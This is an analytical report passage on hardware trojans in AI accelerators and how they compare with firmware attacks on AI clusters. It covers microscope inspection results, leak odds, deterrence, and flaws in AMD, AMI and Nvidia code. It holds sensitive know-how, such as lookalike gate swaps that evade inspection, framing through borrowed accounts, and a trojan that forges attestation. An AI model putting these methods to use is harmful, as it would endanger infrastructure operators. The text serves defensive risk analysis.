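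Identical chips can also help inspectors, who could photograph a different twentieth of the die on each of 20 chips to cover the whole design once. If every chip carries the implant, this works as well as photographing one complete chip, and 20 laboratories could do it at the same time.

Once inspectors have covered the design, using a different detection method helps more than repeating the same one. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes building small loops of gates into a 28nm chip as sensors. Their readings correctly separated every clean test device from every infected one, but the test used only one benchmark trojan, and on an AI accelerator the suspect foundry would also make the sensors. X-ray imaging could show the wiring without destroying the chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the sharpest versions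 need a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays.

### What microscopes have found

The best public evidence about *d* comes from a 2023 experiment reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues inspected four real chips made on processes from 90nm to 28nm. They couldn't put trojans in the chips, which had already been made. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that one researcher instead altered the layout files, so that file and chip differed as they would if the chip had been tampered with. The others had to find ten changes per chip without knowing where to look.

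They milled and etched away the silicon from the back, down to the layer that contains the gates. Then they photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope, stitched the pictures together (4,225 for the 65nm chip) and used software to compare each cell with its label in the layout file.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. They caught all 16 places where the chip had a logic cell but the file showed only filler, and 21 of the 24 where the chip and the file had different logic cells. All three misses were on the 28nm chip. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells out of 3.4 million.

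Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in 2026. They looked only at vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to get a clean pattern for comparison. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier software had missed.

| | 90nm | 65nm | 40nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
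| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False flags in that search | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False flags in that search | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
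| Pairs of cells with different functions and the same via pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last row is a problem for inspectors because a real attacker would choose cells that look alike, whereas Puschner and colleagues made their changes at random. For the matching pairs, Dorschel and colleagues conclude that a search based on vias would fail even with perfect images, so *d* is effectively zero. Their backdoor in the Ibex processor needed only two such swaps at 28nm.

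But that backdoor was always on, so any program that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed it. They expect a version with a hidden trigger to need far more replacements. An attacker might struggle to make every replacement a lookalike, and one visible swap could start an investigation.

A designer can also remove the lookalikes with little effect on the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues told the layout software not to use the nine cell types in the five matching pairs at 28nm, the chip became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power. The foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced.

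Pictures from the back show the cells but not most of the wiring above them, so they would also miss an attack that only reroutes wires, such as the swapped adder inputs that make a chip age early. Finding such an attack would require removing and photographing the metal layers one at a time.

### Inspecting a 3nm accelerator

No public study has tried this kind of inspection on a 3nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as cells shrink. On their scale, where 1 means an identical via pattern, the average similarity between cells with different functions was 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28nm. But they had only one 28nm library, which is weak evidence that the trend continues to 3nm.

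The size of the die is a more certain problem. At the rate the 28nm chip was photographed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover the die's 814 square millimetres. Twenty microscopes, each photographing a different part, could finish in about nine weeks. Smaller features would need finer pictures and more time, although researchers at Ruhr University Bochum point out that some microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips.

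Someone would then have to check the flagged cells. On a die with a billion gates, Dorschel and colleagues' false-flag rate at 28nm would produce about 62,000 flags. One person could review them in roughly a month of working days at ten seconds each. Comparing a second chip would remove the flags caused by dust, because dust, unlike a fleet-wide implant, would not be in the same place on both chips.

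So an accelerator's designer could probably afford a full inspection of each new mask set. A cluster's owner usually couldn't, because the comparison needs the layout file, which Nvidia has for its GPUs but the companies that rent or buy them don't. For HBM, the only company with the full design may be the one under suspicion. SK Hynix could check a base die that TSMC made for it, but an outsider would need Samsung's help to check one of Samsung's.

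An owner without the layout could compare chips with one another, which might reveal an alteration in some of them. But a fleet-wide implant would be in every chip, so the owner would have no clean one for comparison. Many methods that measure power or timing have the same weakness because they need a known clean chip as a reference.

The owner could instead recover the list of gates from the pictures and search it for suspicious circuits. Popryho and colleagues tested three automated detectors on designs with up to 9.7 million connections, after training them on small public examples. One detector could not process the largest designs. The best one had an overall accuracy of 49% to 70%, and it couldn't pinpoint the trigger even when it highlighted part of the right region. Newer AI tools may do better, but for now suspicious circuits are much harder to find without the layout file.

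### Accidents and leaks

The NSA warns that attacks with poor targetability may take effect when the attacker doesn't want them to, which can lead to discovery by coincidence. This is more likely in a large cluster. Suppose a trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit pattern and checks a billion random values a second. A single die would hit the pattern by chance about once in 585 years, but across the example cluster's 200,000 compute dies it would happen about once a day. A longer pattern would avoid this but require a larger circuit. Even if a trojan did go off by accident, operators might replace the affected part without asking why it failed, because they expect some chips to crash.

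People are another way for the secret to get out. If 30 people know it, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so for five years is

0.99^(30 × 5) ≈ 22%

The 1% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. At the higher rate, 30 people would have about a 96% chance of keeping the secret for five years.

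Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though far fewer probably knew about the programme. If only 300 did, the leak rate would be 100 times higher, at about 4 in 10,000. On the other hand, all three secrets eventually came out, and the calculation can't include secrets that never did.

| People who know | Leak rate of 0.0245% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
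|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 78% |
| 30 | 96% | 86% | 22% |
| 100 | 88% | 61% | Under 1% |

*Chance of no leak in five years.*

A leak doesn't always end an operation. Crypto AG's secret, for example, survived the 1977 tip to the Swiss police. A tip about an altered chip might be more dangerous to the attacker, because the designer could learn from it which few square millimetres to photograph.

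The size of the group also matters in NIST's analysis of collusion, but for a different reason. NIST rates the severity of trojan insertion from 0 to 10, and gives it a 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) all collude. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. NIST reasons that a designer knows which rare inputs would make a good trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware that someone might notice.

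That reasoning is weaker for the gate swaps described above, which add no hardware. The ratings also only rank threats by severity, so a threat rated 8 isn't necessarily a third worse than one rated 6. NIST counts the knowledge each participant brings, but not the chance that a participant reveals the attack. An attacker who needs five years of secrecy might make the plan worse by also recruiting the designer's staff.

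NIST also calls testing a critical stage, because compromised testers could let altered chips through. But the designer could still photograph a chip to look for changes.

The chance that the implant stays secret for five years can only be estimated roughly, because reasonable assumptions about inspection and leaks give very different results. With the 64% chance of discovery by inspection and the 22% chance of no leak, it is about 8%. If half of the possible alterations are invisible to inspection and people leak at 0.1% a year, it is 48%.

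### What exposure would cost

TSMC would have a great deal to lose if a compromise were discovered. It says it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Its ten largest customers brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024, according to its annual report, so most of the damage could come from a few companies cutting their orders.

Those companies would have trouble leaving quickly. Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's 2025 revenue at around 19%. Focus Taiwan reports 2025 sales of $122.54 billion for TSMC and $12.63 billion for Samsung's foundry business. Nvidia's orders were therefore worth about $23 billion, and Samsung would have had to nearly triple its foundry sales to take them all.

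Suspicion alone can be expensive for a company that customers can replace. Super Micro's shares closed 41% lower on the day Bloomberg Businessweek published its 2018 story about spy chips, according to *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking* (Vanian, 2018). The company replied that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had ever told it of one (Supermicro, 2018). *Apple Suppliers and Lenovo Are Being Hammered by That Chinese Spy Chip* (Meyer, 2018) reports that TSMC's shares fell 1.6%, apparently because it supplied Apple. These falls reflect investors' fear rather than lost orders, and nobody had proved the allegations.

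The foundry and its shareholders bear this kind of loss, so TSMC's managers have a strong reason to refuse a government's request and to watch their own staff. The prospect of that loss does much less to deter a foreign spy agency that has bribed an engineer. A government hostile to Taiwan might even welcome TSMC's disgrace, in which case the "loss" in the attacker's condition would be a gain.

A spy agency mainly risks retaliation and the loss of its access, and retaliation requires knowing whom to blame. An altered gate doesn't reveal who altered it. If the foundry's archived copy of the layout matches the designer's original but the mask data don't, someone probably made the change inside the plant or its mask shop. If the archived copy also differs from the original, someone may have changed the layout in transit to the foundry. In either case one person could have done it, and investigators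 would still have to find out who paid that person.

Suppose that the 30-unit loss in the opening example consists entirely of retaliation, and that investigators who discover the implant have only a 25% chance of identifying the government behind it. The expected loss then drops from 12 units to 3, and the value of tampering rises from 3 units to 12. Firmware attacks also benefit from anonymity, so the government might still prefer a firmware attack. Even a correct accusation may bring little punishment, judging by the muted response to the Crypto AG revelations.

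*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab et al., 2017) calculates how large a fine must be to make tampering unprofitable. In its model, a manufacturer chooses among four trojans that do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage. The buyer can test for two types at a time, and a test for the right type always detects the trojan. The manufacturer stops gaining once the fine reaches about 3 units, a quarter of the damage from the worst trojan. Such a small fine is enough because the buyer tests for the worst trojan about 80% of the time.

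The result depends on reliable tests. If a test for the right type of trojan worked only 10% of the time, a buyer who always tested for the worst trojan would still need a fine of 108 units, because 0.9 × 12 = 0.1 × 108. Saad and colleagues chose their damage figures for illustration and say that no empirical data exist. But judging by this arithmetic, better inspection may be a more practical deterrent than threatening a huge penalty, especially when the buyer can't easily stop buying.

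A designer also shouldn't judge its inspections only by the tampering it has caught. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes a model by Das and colleagues in which the defender first studies the attacker's habits, which gives the attacker a reason to "play dumb" then. By making a few clumsy swaps, an attacker could leave a designer too confident in its microscope inspections.

### When the threat of exposure fails

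Once a war has started, an attacker may have no customers left to lose and may already face sanctions. Exposure would then do it little further harm and would not deter it from sending the shutdown signal. But the attacker would have had to alter the masks in peacetime, perhaps years earlier, when discovery could still have brought sanctions or helped start the war too soon. The threat of discovery can therefore deter an attacker from inserting a trojan, even if it would not prevent the trojan's use in wartime. This deterrent is weaker against a government that already expects to fight within the chips' lifetime.

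Using a trojan only once has a similar effect without a war. A trojan that disables a cluster has to stay secret only until the attacker uses it, while one that copies keys has to stay secret for years. If inspectors and leaks together had a 20% chance of exposing a trojan each year, it would have an 80% chance of staying secret for one year and a 33% chance of staying secret for five. The attacker would like to insert it shortly before the crisis, but chips take months to make and install, and few governments know that far ahead when a crisis will come.

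The attacker could also frame someone else. Chen Wei-chieh used a borrowed account to read TSMC's files. An attacker who altered a layout the same way would leave records pointing to the account's owner, and a spy agency could choose an owner with family or business ties to a rival country. A government that acted on those records might punish the wrong state.

An attacker who mainly wanted to damage TSMC, or to turn the United States against Taiwan, might want somebody to find the altered chip. The trojan wouldn't have to work, and a crude extra circuit that any competent inspector could spot would suit this purpose better than lookalike gates. Investigators who found a trojan would therefore have to consider who gained from its discovery, as well as who could have used it.

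## Comparing silicon tampering with firmware attacks

In the worked example above, a firmware attack was worth almost four times as much to the attacker as an altered chip. The inputs were illustrative, but those for firmware attacks can be checked against a public record. Researchers have published serious flaws in many layers of the code that AI servers run, and attackers have already exploited some of them.

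### The code an attacker could replace

Someone can replace most of a cluster's code after the chips leave the factory. The numbers below are for the example cluster, which has chips in the same proportions as a Vera Rubin rack.

| Device | Number | Replaceable code | Who normally signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 100,000 | Firmware on the module, plus firmware that the driver loads at start-up | Nvidia |
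| NIC, including BlueField-4 | 225,000 | Firmware in flash memory; BlueField-4 also runs its own operating system | Nvidia and the operating system's supplier |
| Network switch | About 4,700 | Firmware and a network operating system | The switch maker or software supplier |
| CPU | 50,000 | Start-up firmware (BIOS or UEFI), and microcode on AMD and Intel chips | The server maker and the CPU maker |
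| Management controller | At least 25,000 | A small operating system with remote-control software | The server maker |
| Server software | On every server | GPU driver and container tools | Nvidia, the Linux supplier or the owner |

Devices of the same model usually run the same firmware, so a flaw in it can be as widespread as a fleet-wide implant without anyone having altered a mask. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts NICs, switches and their firmware among the things an owner has to trust, and notes that buyers have little leverage because few companies sell them. It also warns about management controllers, because an attacker who takes over the management system can spread through a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson explain that these controllers work independently of the server's operating system and can change the server's start-up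 settings, install firmware and control how it boots.

### How signing and secure boot work

Before releasing firmware, a company computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hash with a private key. The device stores the matching public key, or a hash of that key, in permanent memory or fuses.

In *secure boot*, the device's root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the operating system loads. Many devices make the same check before they accept an update, and some also refuse older versions, which an attacker might reinstall to bring back a known flaw. Through *attestation*, a device can also send its owner a signed list of the hashes of the code it loaded.

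A valid signature shows who approved the code, but approved code can still contain mistakes. The protection also fails if the signature check is faulty, someone steals the private key, or the company unknowingly signs malicious code.

### AMD's faulty signature check

For years, AMD's server processors had a faulty check on microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. AMD updates microcode to fix faults. On 25 September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make its processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

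*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that AMD used a function designed to authenticate messages with a secret key where it needed a secure hash. Anyone who knew the key could forge an update, and every processor that used the key had to contain a copy. The researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication from the first generation of its Zen processors until at least the fourth.

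An attacker needs administrator access to the server, which the server's operator already has. AMD says the flaw could defeat SEV, a feature that protects a customer's virtual machine from that operator. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that malicious microcode could also make the processor execute instructions incorrectly. On its own, such microcode disappears when the processor resets, so the attacker would have to load it again each time.

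The repair had to pass through several companies. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December 2024, and Google published the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after reporting it. ASUS had already revealed in January that the flaw existed by mentioning the unreleased fix on a public support page. In April, AMD added its fifth-generation processors to the list of affected products. In June, MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) passed on AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explained that a complete repair still needs new start-up firmware from each server's maker, and that Ubuntu was still preparing some older releases for the new microcode.

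The flaw doesn't affect Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which use Arm's instruction set, but many other AI servers have AMD processors. It is the closest public parallel to a trojan in a root of trust, although there is no evidence that anyone planted it. The faulty check was in the processor's permanent memory, and the first Zen chips went on sale in 2017, so the flaw went unreported for about seven years. Anyone who found it in that time could have bypassed the check without access to a foundry.

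AMD could still repair the flaw, because another processor on the chip can install a corrected check before the main cores start. So firmware can sometimes work around a fault in the circuits, although someone designing a trojan would try to prevent that.

### A management-controller flaw that attackers used

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller firmware from the American company AMI. An attacker with a network connection to the controller can get past the login without a password or an account. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Eclypsium lists AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the companies whose servers use MegaRAC.

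On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline to apply the manufacturer's fix, or to stop using the product if there was no fix. The deadline was 127 days after the disclosure.

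The CISA listing shows that attackers use this kind of access, which nobody can yet show for foundry trojans. It isn't evidence that anyone has attacked an AI cluster this way, because CISA didn't name the attackers or their victims. Secure boot wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because the flawed code was AMI's own. Isolating the management network makes an owner much safer, since an outsider then has to get into that network first.

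### Flaws in Nvidia's software

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers, which are software packages that share one operating system, access to a server's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 and quotes Nvidia's warning that an attacker could steal or alter data. On a cloud service that runs customers' containers, the attacker might only need to be a customer. The server's owner could fix the flaw by installing a new version of the toolkit, without waiting for a server maker.

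In May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives the worst a severity of 8.8 and says it could let an attacker run code, gain privileges or steal data. An attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for research, warned its members that the Linux driver flaws were most likely to affect them.

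Nvidia's next large batch, disclosed on 30 September 2026, was much bigger, with 114 flaws, including 98 in its GPU drivers, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Some of the 98 were in firmware, and Nvidia rated 63 of them high severity. The other 16 were in software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the worst of those 16 scored 9.9. It affects the Linux program that manages the sharing, so it matters more to cloud companies than to a lab that gives whole machines to one training run.

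Attackers can also target the software that manages the network. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reports that Nvidia fixed flaws in Unified Fabric Manager in August. Operators use this program to configure and monitor InfiniBand networks, which many AI clusters use instead of Ethernet. An attacker who controlled the program could redirect or cut off traffic without altering the firmware on any switch.

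Software can sometimes exploit the physics of a chip, too. Guo and Tomlinson cite GPUHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses GPU memory until nearby bits flip, which can make a model much less accurate. Some corruption trojans are meant to have the same effect, but GPUHammer works on an unaltered chip. The researchers demonstrated it on a workstation card without HBM, and error correction stops most such flips, so it isn't yet a practical way to sabotage a large training run.

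### Stolen keys and poisoned updates

Attackers have stolen signing keys from hardware companies more than once. In 2022 hackers took two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. In 2023, after hackers broke into the computer maker MSI, the security company Binarly found leaked firmware-signing keys for 57 products and start-up keys for 116 products. Manufacturers burn a hash of the start-up key into fuses, so MSI couldn't simply replace those keys in machines it had already sold.

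Attackers who can get a company to sign their code don't need to steal its signing key. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates for Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the signed updates, but the spies went further into only a small fraction of their networks.

An earlier attack on ASUS was even more selective. Kaspersky, a security company, reported in 2019 that attackers had distributed a malicious signed update through ASUS's update service. The malware reached tens of thousands of computers but looked for only about 600 network addresses. A foundry trojan can't contain a list like that, because the target's machines don't exist when the chip is made.

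### Scoring the attacks

The scores below use the NSA's scale, on which 1 means cheapest or most useful for the attacker. They are judgments and assume the attacker is a foreign spy agency that can't give orders to TSMC or Nvidia. The trojans in the table are meant to shut down accelerators, and the firmware flaw gives the attacker full control of a device.

| | Fleet-wide silicon trojan | Targeted silicon trojan | Stolen signing key | Malicious signed update | Ordinary firmware flaw |
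|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Technology | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of effect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Targetability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall level** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **1** |
| Persistence | Life of the chip | Life of the chip | Until devices stop accepting the key | Until a clean reinstallation | Until a patch, or longer if the attacker plants code |
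| Deniability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Repair time | Months to years | Weeks to months | Weeks, or never on some devices | Days to weeks | Days to more than a year |

**Access.** A fleet-wide trojan might need only one well-placed foundry engineer, who would have to get past the foundry's checks. A targeted trojan also needs someone else to steer the altered chips to the right customer, which puts it in the hardest grade. Companies usually keep important signing keys on isolated machines. The NSA counts an isolated network as one difficult point of access, and any network connected to the internet as an available one, whatever its security. The available networks probably include those with the computers that build a company's updates, and those with many of the servers that have firmware flaws. Isolating a cluster's management network would raise the last score to 2.

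**Technology.** No one has published a working trojan in a 3nm accelerator, so both silicon attacks get a 2. The firmware attacks need only ordinary programming and security tools.

**Investment.** Finding the right circuit in an accelerator would probably take a team of specialists. A targeted trojan needs people in more places and perhaps a second mask set. Stealing a key or getting into a company's build system could also take more than six person-years, the limit for a score of 1. Finding a flaw can take much less. AMD's advisory credits five Google researchers with finding the microcode flaw, and they probably each spent less than a year on it.

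For **value of effect**, shutting down or taking over a cluster scores 1. Stealing a signing key scores 2 because the attacker can't use it without also finding a way to install code on the target's machines.

**Targetability.** With a fleet-wide trojan, the attacker can't be sure which clusters the shutdown signal will reach, because each owner decides how to connect its network. The targeted version scores better because an attacker who knows the customer in advance can plan for that customer's network. With the firmware attacks, the attacker can choose a device after it is in service. A malicious update can also check where it is running before acting, as the ASUS malware did.

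**Persistence.** Guo and Tomlinson warn that firmware implants can survive both a new operating system and a new disk. For an attacker, the advantage of tampering with silicon is that the change also survives when the owner rewrites every flash chip on the board.

Exploiting an accidental firmware bug is the most deniable attack, because nobody planted the bug and anyone could have found it. A fleet-wide trojan is nearly as deniable, though investigators would start at the foundry. Trojans in only one customer's chips narrow suspicion to the few people who knew where those chips were going. Stealing a key or pushing a malicious update usually leaves traces in the company's computers.

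**Repair time.** Replacing chips made with altered masks could take months, or years if every customer needed new ones at once. A targeted trojan affects fewer chips, and ordinary stock could replace them. A company that finds malicious code in its update can release a clean version within days, but a stolen key may work indefinitely on devices that hold its hash in fuses. The AMD case explains why repair times for firmware flaws vary so widely.

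Only the ordinary firmware flaw stays at level 1. If a government commanded the foundry, the fleet-wide trojan's access score would fall to 1, but the trojan would still be at level 2 because the technology is untested.

### What only silicon can do

A trojan can sit beneath the root of trust, where secure boot can't detect it. If someone altered the circuit that compares signatures so that it accepted one forged signature, the chip would still reject every other unsigned file and so pass its tests. If the trojan also altered the circuit that records which code has loaded, the chip could send the owner a valid attestation of firmware that it wasn't running.

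An owner who suspects that ordinary firmware has been tampered with can connect a reader to the flash chip and compare its contents with a clean copy. There is no similarly quick check for silicon. A trojan in the silicon also doesn't depend on which software or firmware version the owner runs, so installing updates promptly doesn't protect against it.

The most useful trojan might therefore be a very small one that only weakens the signature check. The attacker could write the malicious firmware years later, when the target's models and network are known, which avoids most of the timing problem described earlier. But the attacker would still need a way to deliver that firmware, so this plan requires both a foundry attack and a conventional break-in.

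Few attackers would choose to tamper with silicon. A criminal who wants money can't wait for a chip to go through manufacturing. A spy who wants model weights can start right away, trying one flaw after another until something works. A government that only wants keys could copy them on a chip test floor.

A silicon trojan best suits a government that expects a crisis within the life of the chips, needs to be able to shut down a rival's best-defended cluster on a particular day, and expects the rival to find its firmware implants. It would probably also want control of a foundry or a very well-placed engineer. Even this government should also try firmware, because it couldn't be sure that its trojan would ever receive the signal to activate.

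### How AI changes the comparison

Nvidia disclosed eight times as many flaws in September 2026 as it did in May. Better AI tools are an obvious possible reason, but a large internal review could also explain the increase, and neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu reports how the flaws were found. Either way, the software had at least 114 flaws, and attackers could have been looking for them too.

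There is clearer evidence that AI can both find and repair flaws. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so they could probably do better now.

Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI makes attacks cheaper and helps less skilled attackers exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. According to data they cite, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018. They don't give a unit, so the figure indicates only the direction of the change.

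A shorter time to attack is a problem because repairs still depend on people. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, someone responsible for a financial customer's GPU servers asked whether they had to install the May fix. The servers had no outside connection, and the company had no Nvidia support contract. Dell, which made the servers, had told them to ask Nvidia. Even if AI could write a patch in minutes, the patch would still take weeks to reach servers like these.

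A frontier lab should be able to install firmware updates faster. If each update stopped the whole example cluster for an hour, monthly updates would take 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of its computing time. Testing is a better reason for delay, because a faulty update could disable all 100,000 accelerators.

What matters to an attacker is how many working flaws it has when it needs one. On average that number is

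flaws found per year × years each one stays unpatched

Suppose an agency finds four useful flaws a year and each lasts 18 months. It then has six available on average. If it finds them at random times, the chance of having at least one on a given day is 1 − e⁻⁶, or about 99.8%. Now suppose AI lets the agency find 20 a year, but defenders close each one in three months. The average falls only to five, which keeps the chance above 99%. As long as plenty of flaws remain to be found, AI on both sides hardly changes the attacker's position, and altering a chip is still not worth the expense.

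If defenders start to run out of flaws to fix, the agency may no longer have one when it needs it. If it finds one a year and each lasts five weeks, it has about 0.1 usable flaws on average and about a 9% chance of having one on a given day. A government in a crisis can't wait for the next flaw, though a thief can. In the earlier worked example, altering the chip becomes the better choice once the firmware attack's chance of success falls below 6.5%. With a 9% chance of having a flaw, that would happen if a third of the agency's attempts to use one failed.

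Nobody knows whether defenders could get there, or how soon. Nvidia keeps releasing new drivers and firmware, which bring new mistakes, and the 114 flaws in September suggest that the code still had many old ones.

AI could also make the silicon attack easier by shortening the search for the right circuit in an accelerator, perhaps enough to lower the investment score of a fleet-wide trojan from 2 to 1. It can't get an engineer assigned to the right job or shorten the months that wafers spend in the plant. The chip's designer could use the same tools to look for the change.

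AI therefore probably makes firmware attacks more attractive relative to silicon tampering for the next few years. Owners who patch quickly, keep their firmware small and isolate their management networks are the most likely to reverse this effect, and they also have the most reason to worry about tampering at the foundry.

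## Deciding whether moving or spreading production helps

An American cluster owner who distrusts foreign factories can now buy accelerators with compute dies made in Arizona. But TSMC still sends those dies to Taiwan to join them to their memory, and most of the other American plants that matter to an AI cluster are unfinished or make other products.

### What the American plants make

TSMC's first plant in Phoenix has made chips in volume on N4, a 4nm-class process, since late 2024. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the plant's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. Apple says the plant is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Assuming those chips average 100 square millimetres and 90% of them work, Apple alone uses about 14,500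 wafers a month. The example cluster's compute dies need about 4,500 wafers, or roughly nine days of production at that rate.

So the plant can make enough chips for a large cluster, but not with the newest process. It can make Nvidia's 4nm Blackwell dies but not the 3nm Rubin dies. The second Phoenix plant should start making 3nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). TSMC finished that building in 2025. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* says the wait is long because making a chip now takes more than 1,000 steps, and engineers can need a year or more after the machines arrive to transfer the process and get the line working.

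Later plants are further from production. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that machines would start arriving at the third plant in September 2027. TSMC plans to make 2nm chips there by the end of the decade. It broke ground on the fifth plant on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date.

Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, has no confirmed volume production yet. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that production had started. But *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported in November that even trial operations were a month away, with mass production in 2027. Samsung may have run some early sample wafers, which would fit both reports. Tesla is the plant's main customer, under a $16.5 billion deal. *Samsung's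 US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) reports that possible 2nm orders from Broadcom depend on how well the plant performs. Those orders would matter more to AI clusters if they covered Broadcom's switch chips or Google's TPUs.

The entries below for Intel, SK Hynix and Micron rest on the companies' announced plans, so a buyer should check the dates.

| Company and site | In volume production | Planned | What still depends on Asia |
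|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | 4nm logic, including Blackwell dies | 3nm in 2027; 2nm by the end of the decade | Packaging, and probably masks |
| Samsung, Taylor | Nothing confirmed | 2nm chips for Tesla in 2027 | Probably mask data and process development |
| Intel, Arizona | Its 18A process, mostly for its own processors | More outside customers | Some packaging and test |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Nothing | HBM stacking from late 2028 | The memory dies, from South Korea |
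| Micron, Idaho | Nothing at its new plant | Memory dies from 2027 | HBM, which it makes mainly in Taiwan and Japan |
| Amkor, Arizona | Nothing | Advanced packaging from early 2028 | Dies and memory, depending on the product |

### What the governments agreed

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 planned plants. President Trump gave the total as $365 billion at the December ceremony, but GeekRadar reports that TSMC kept to $265 billion.

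These totals have no firm schedule. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the timing would depend on the market and that the company was also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan. According to the City of Phoenix, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the company completes the plants it has announced. Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

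The US government is paying part of the cost. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC's first three plants were in line for $5 billion in loans and 25% tax credits on top of the $6.6 billion grant. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35% for plants that start construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain the December groundbreaking.

Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to support another $250 billion. A company that builds American plants can also import chips free of certain tariffs, up to 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times the new capacity afterwards. This exemption grows with the company's American capacity, regardless of who prepares the masks or who can inspect them.

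Taiwanese officials have described a rule that keeps Taiwanese companies' plants abroad two generations behind the newest process on the island. An owner who insists on dies made in the United States may therefore have to accept older chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

### One accelerator from Arizona

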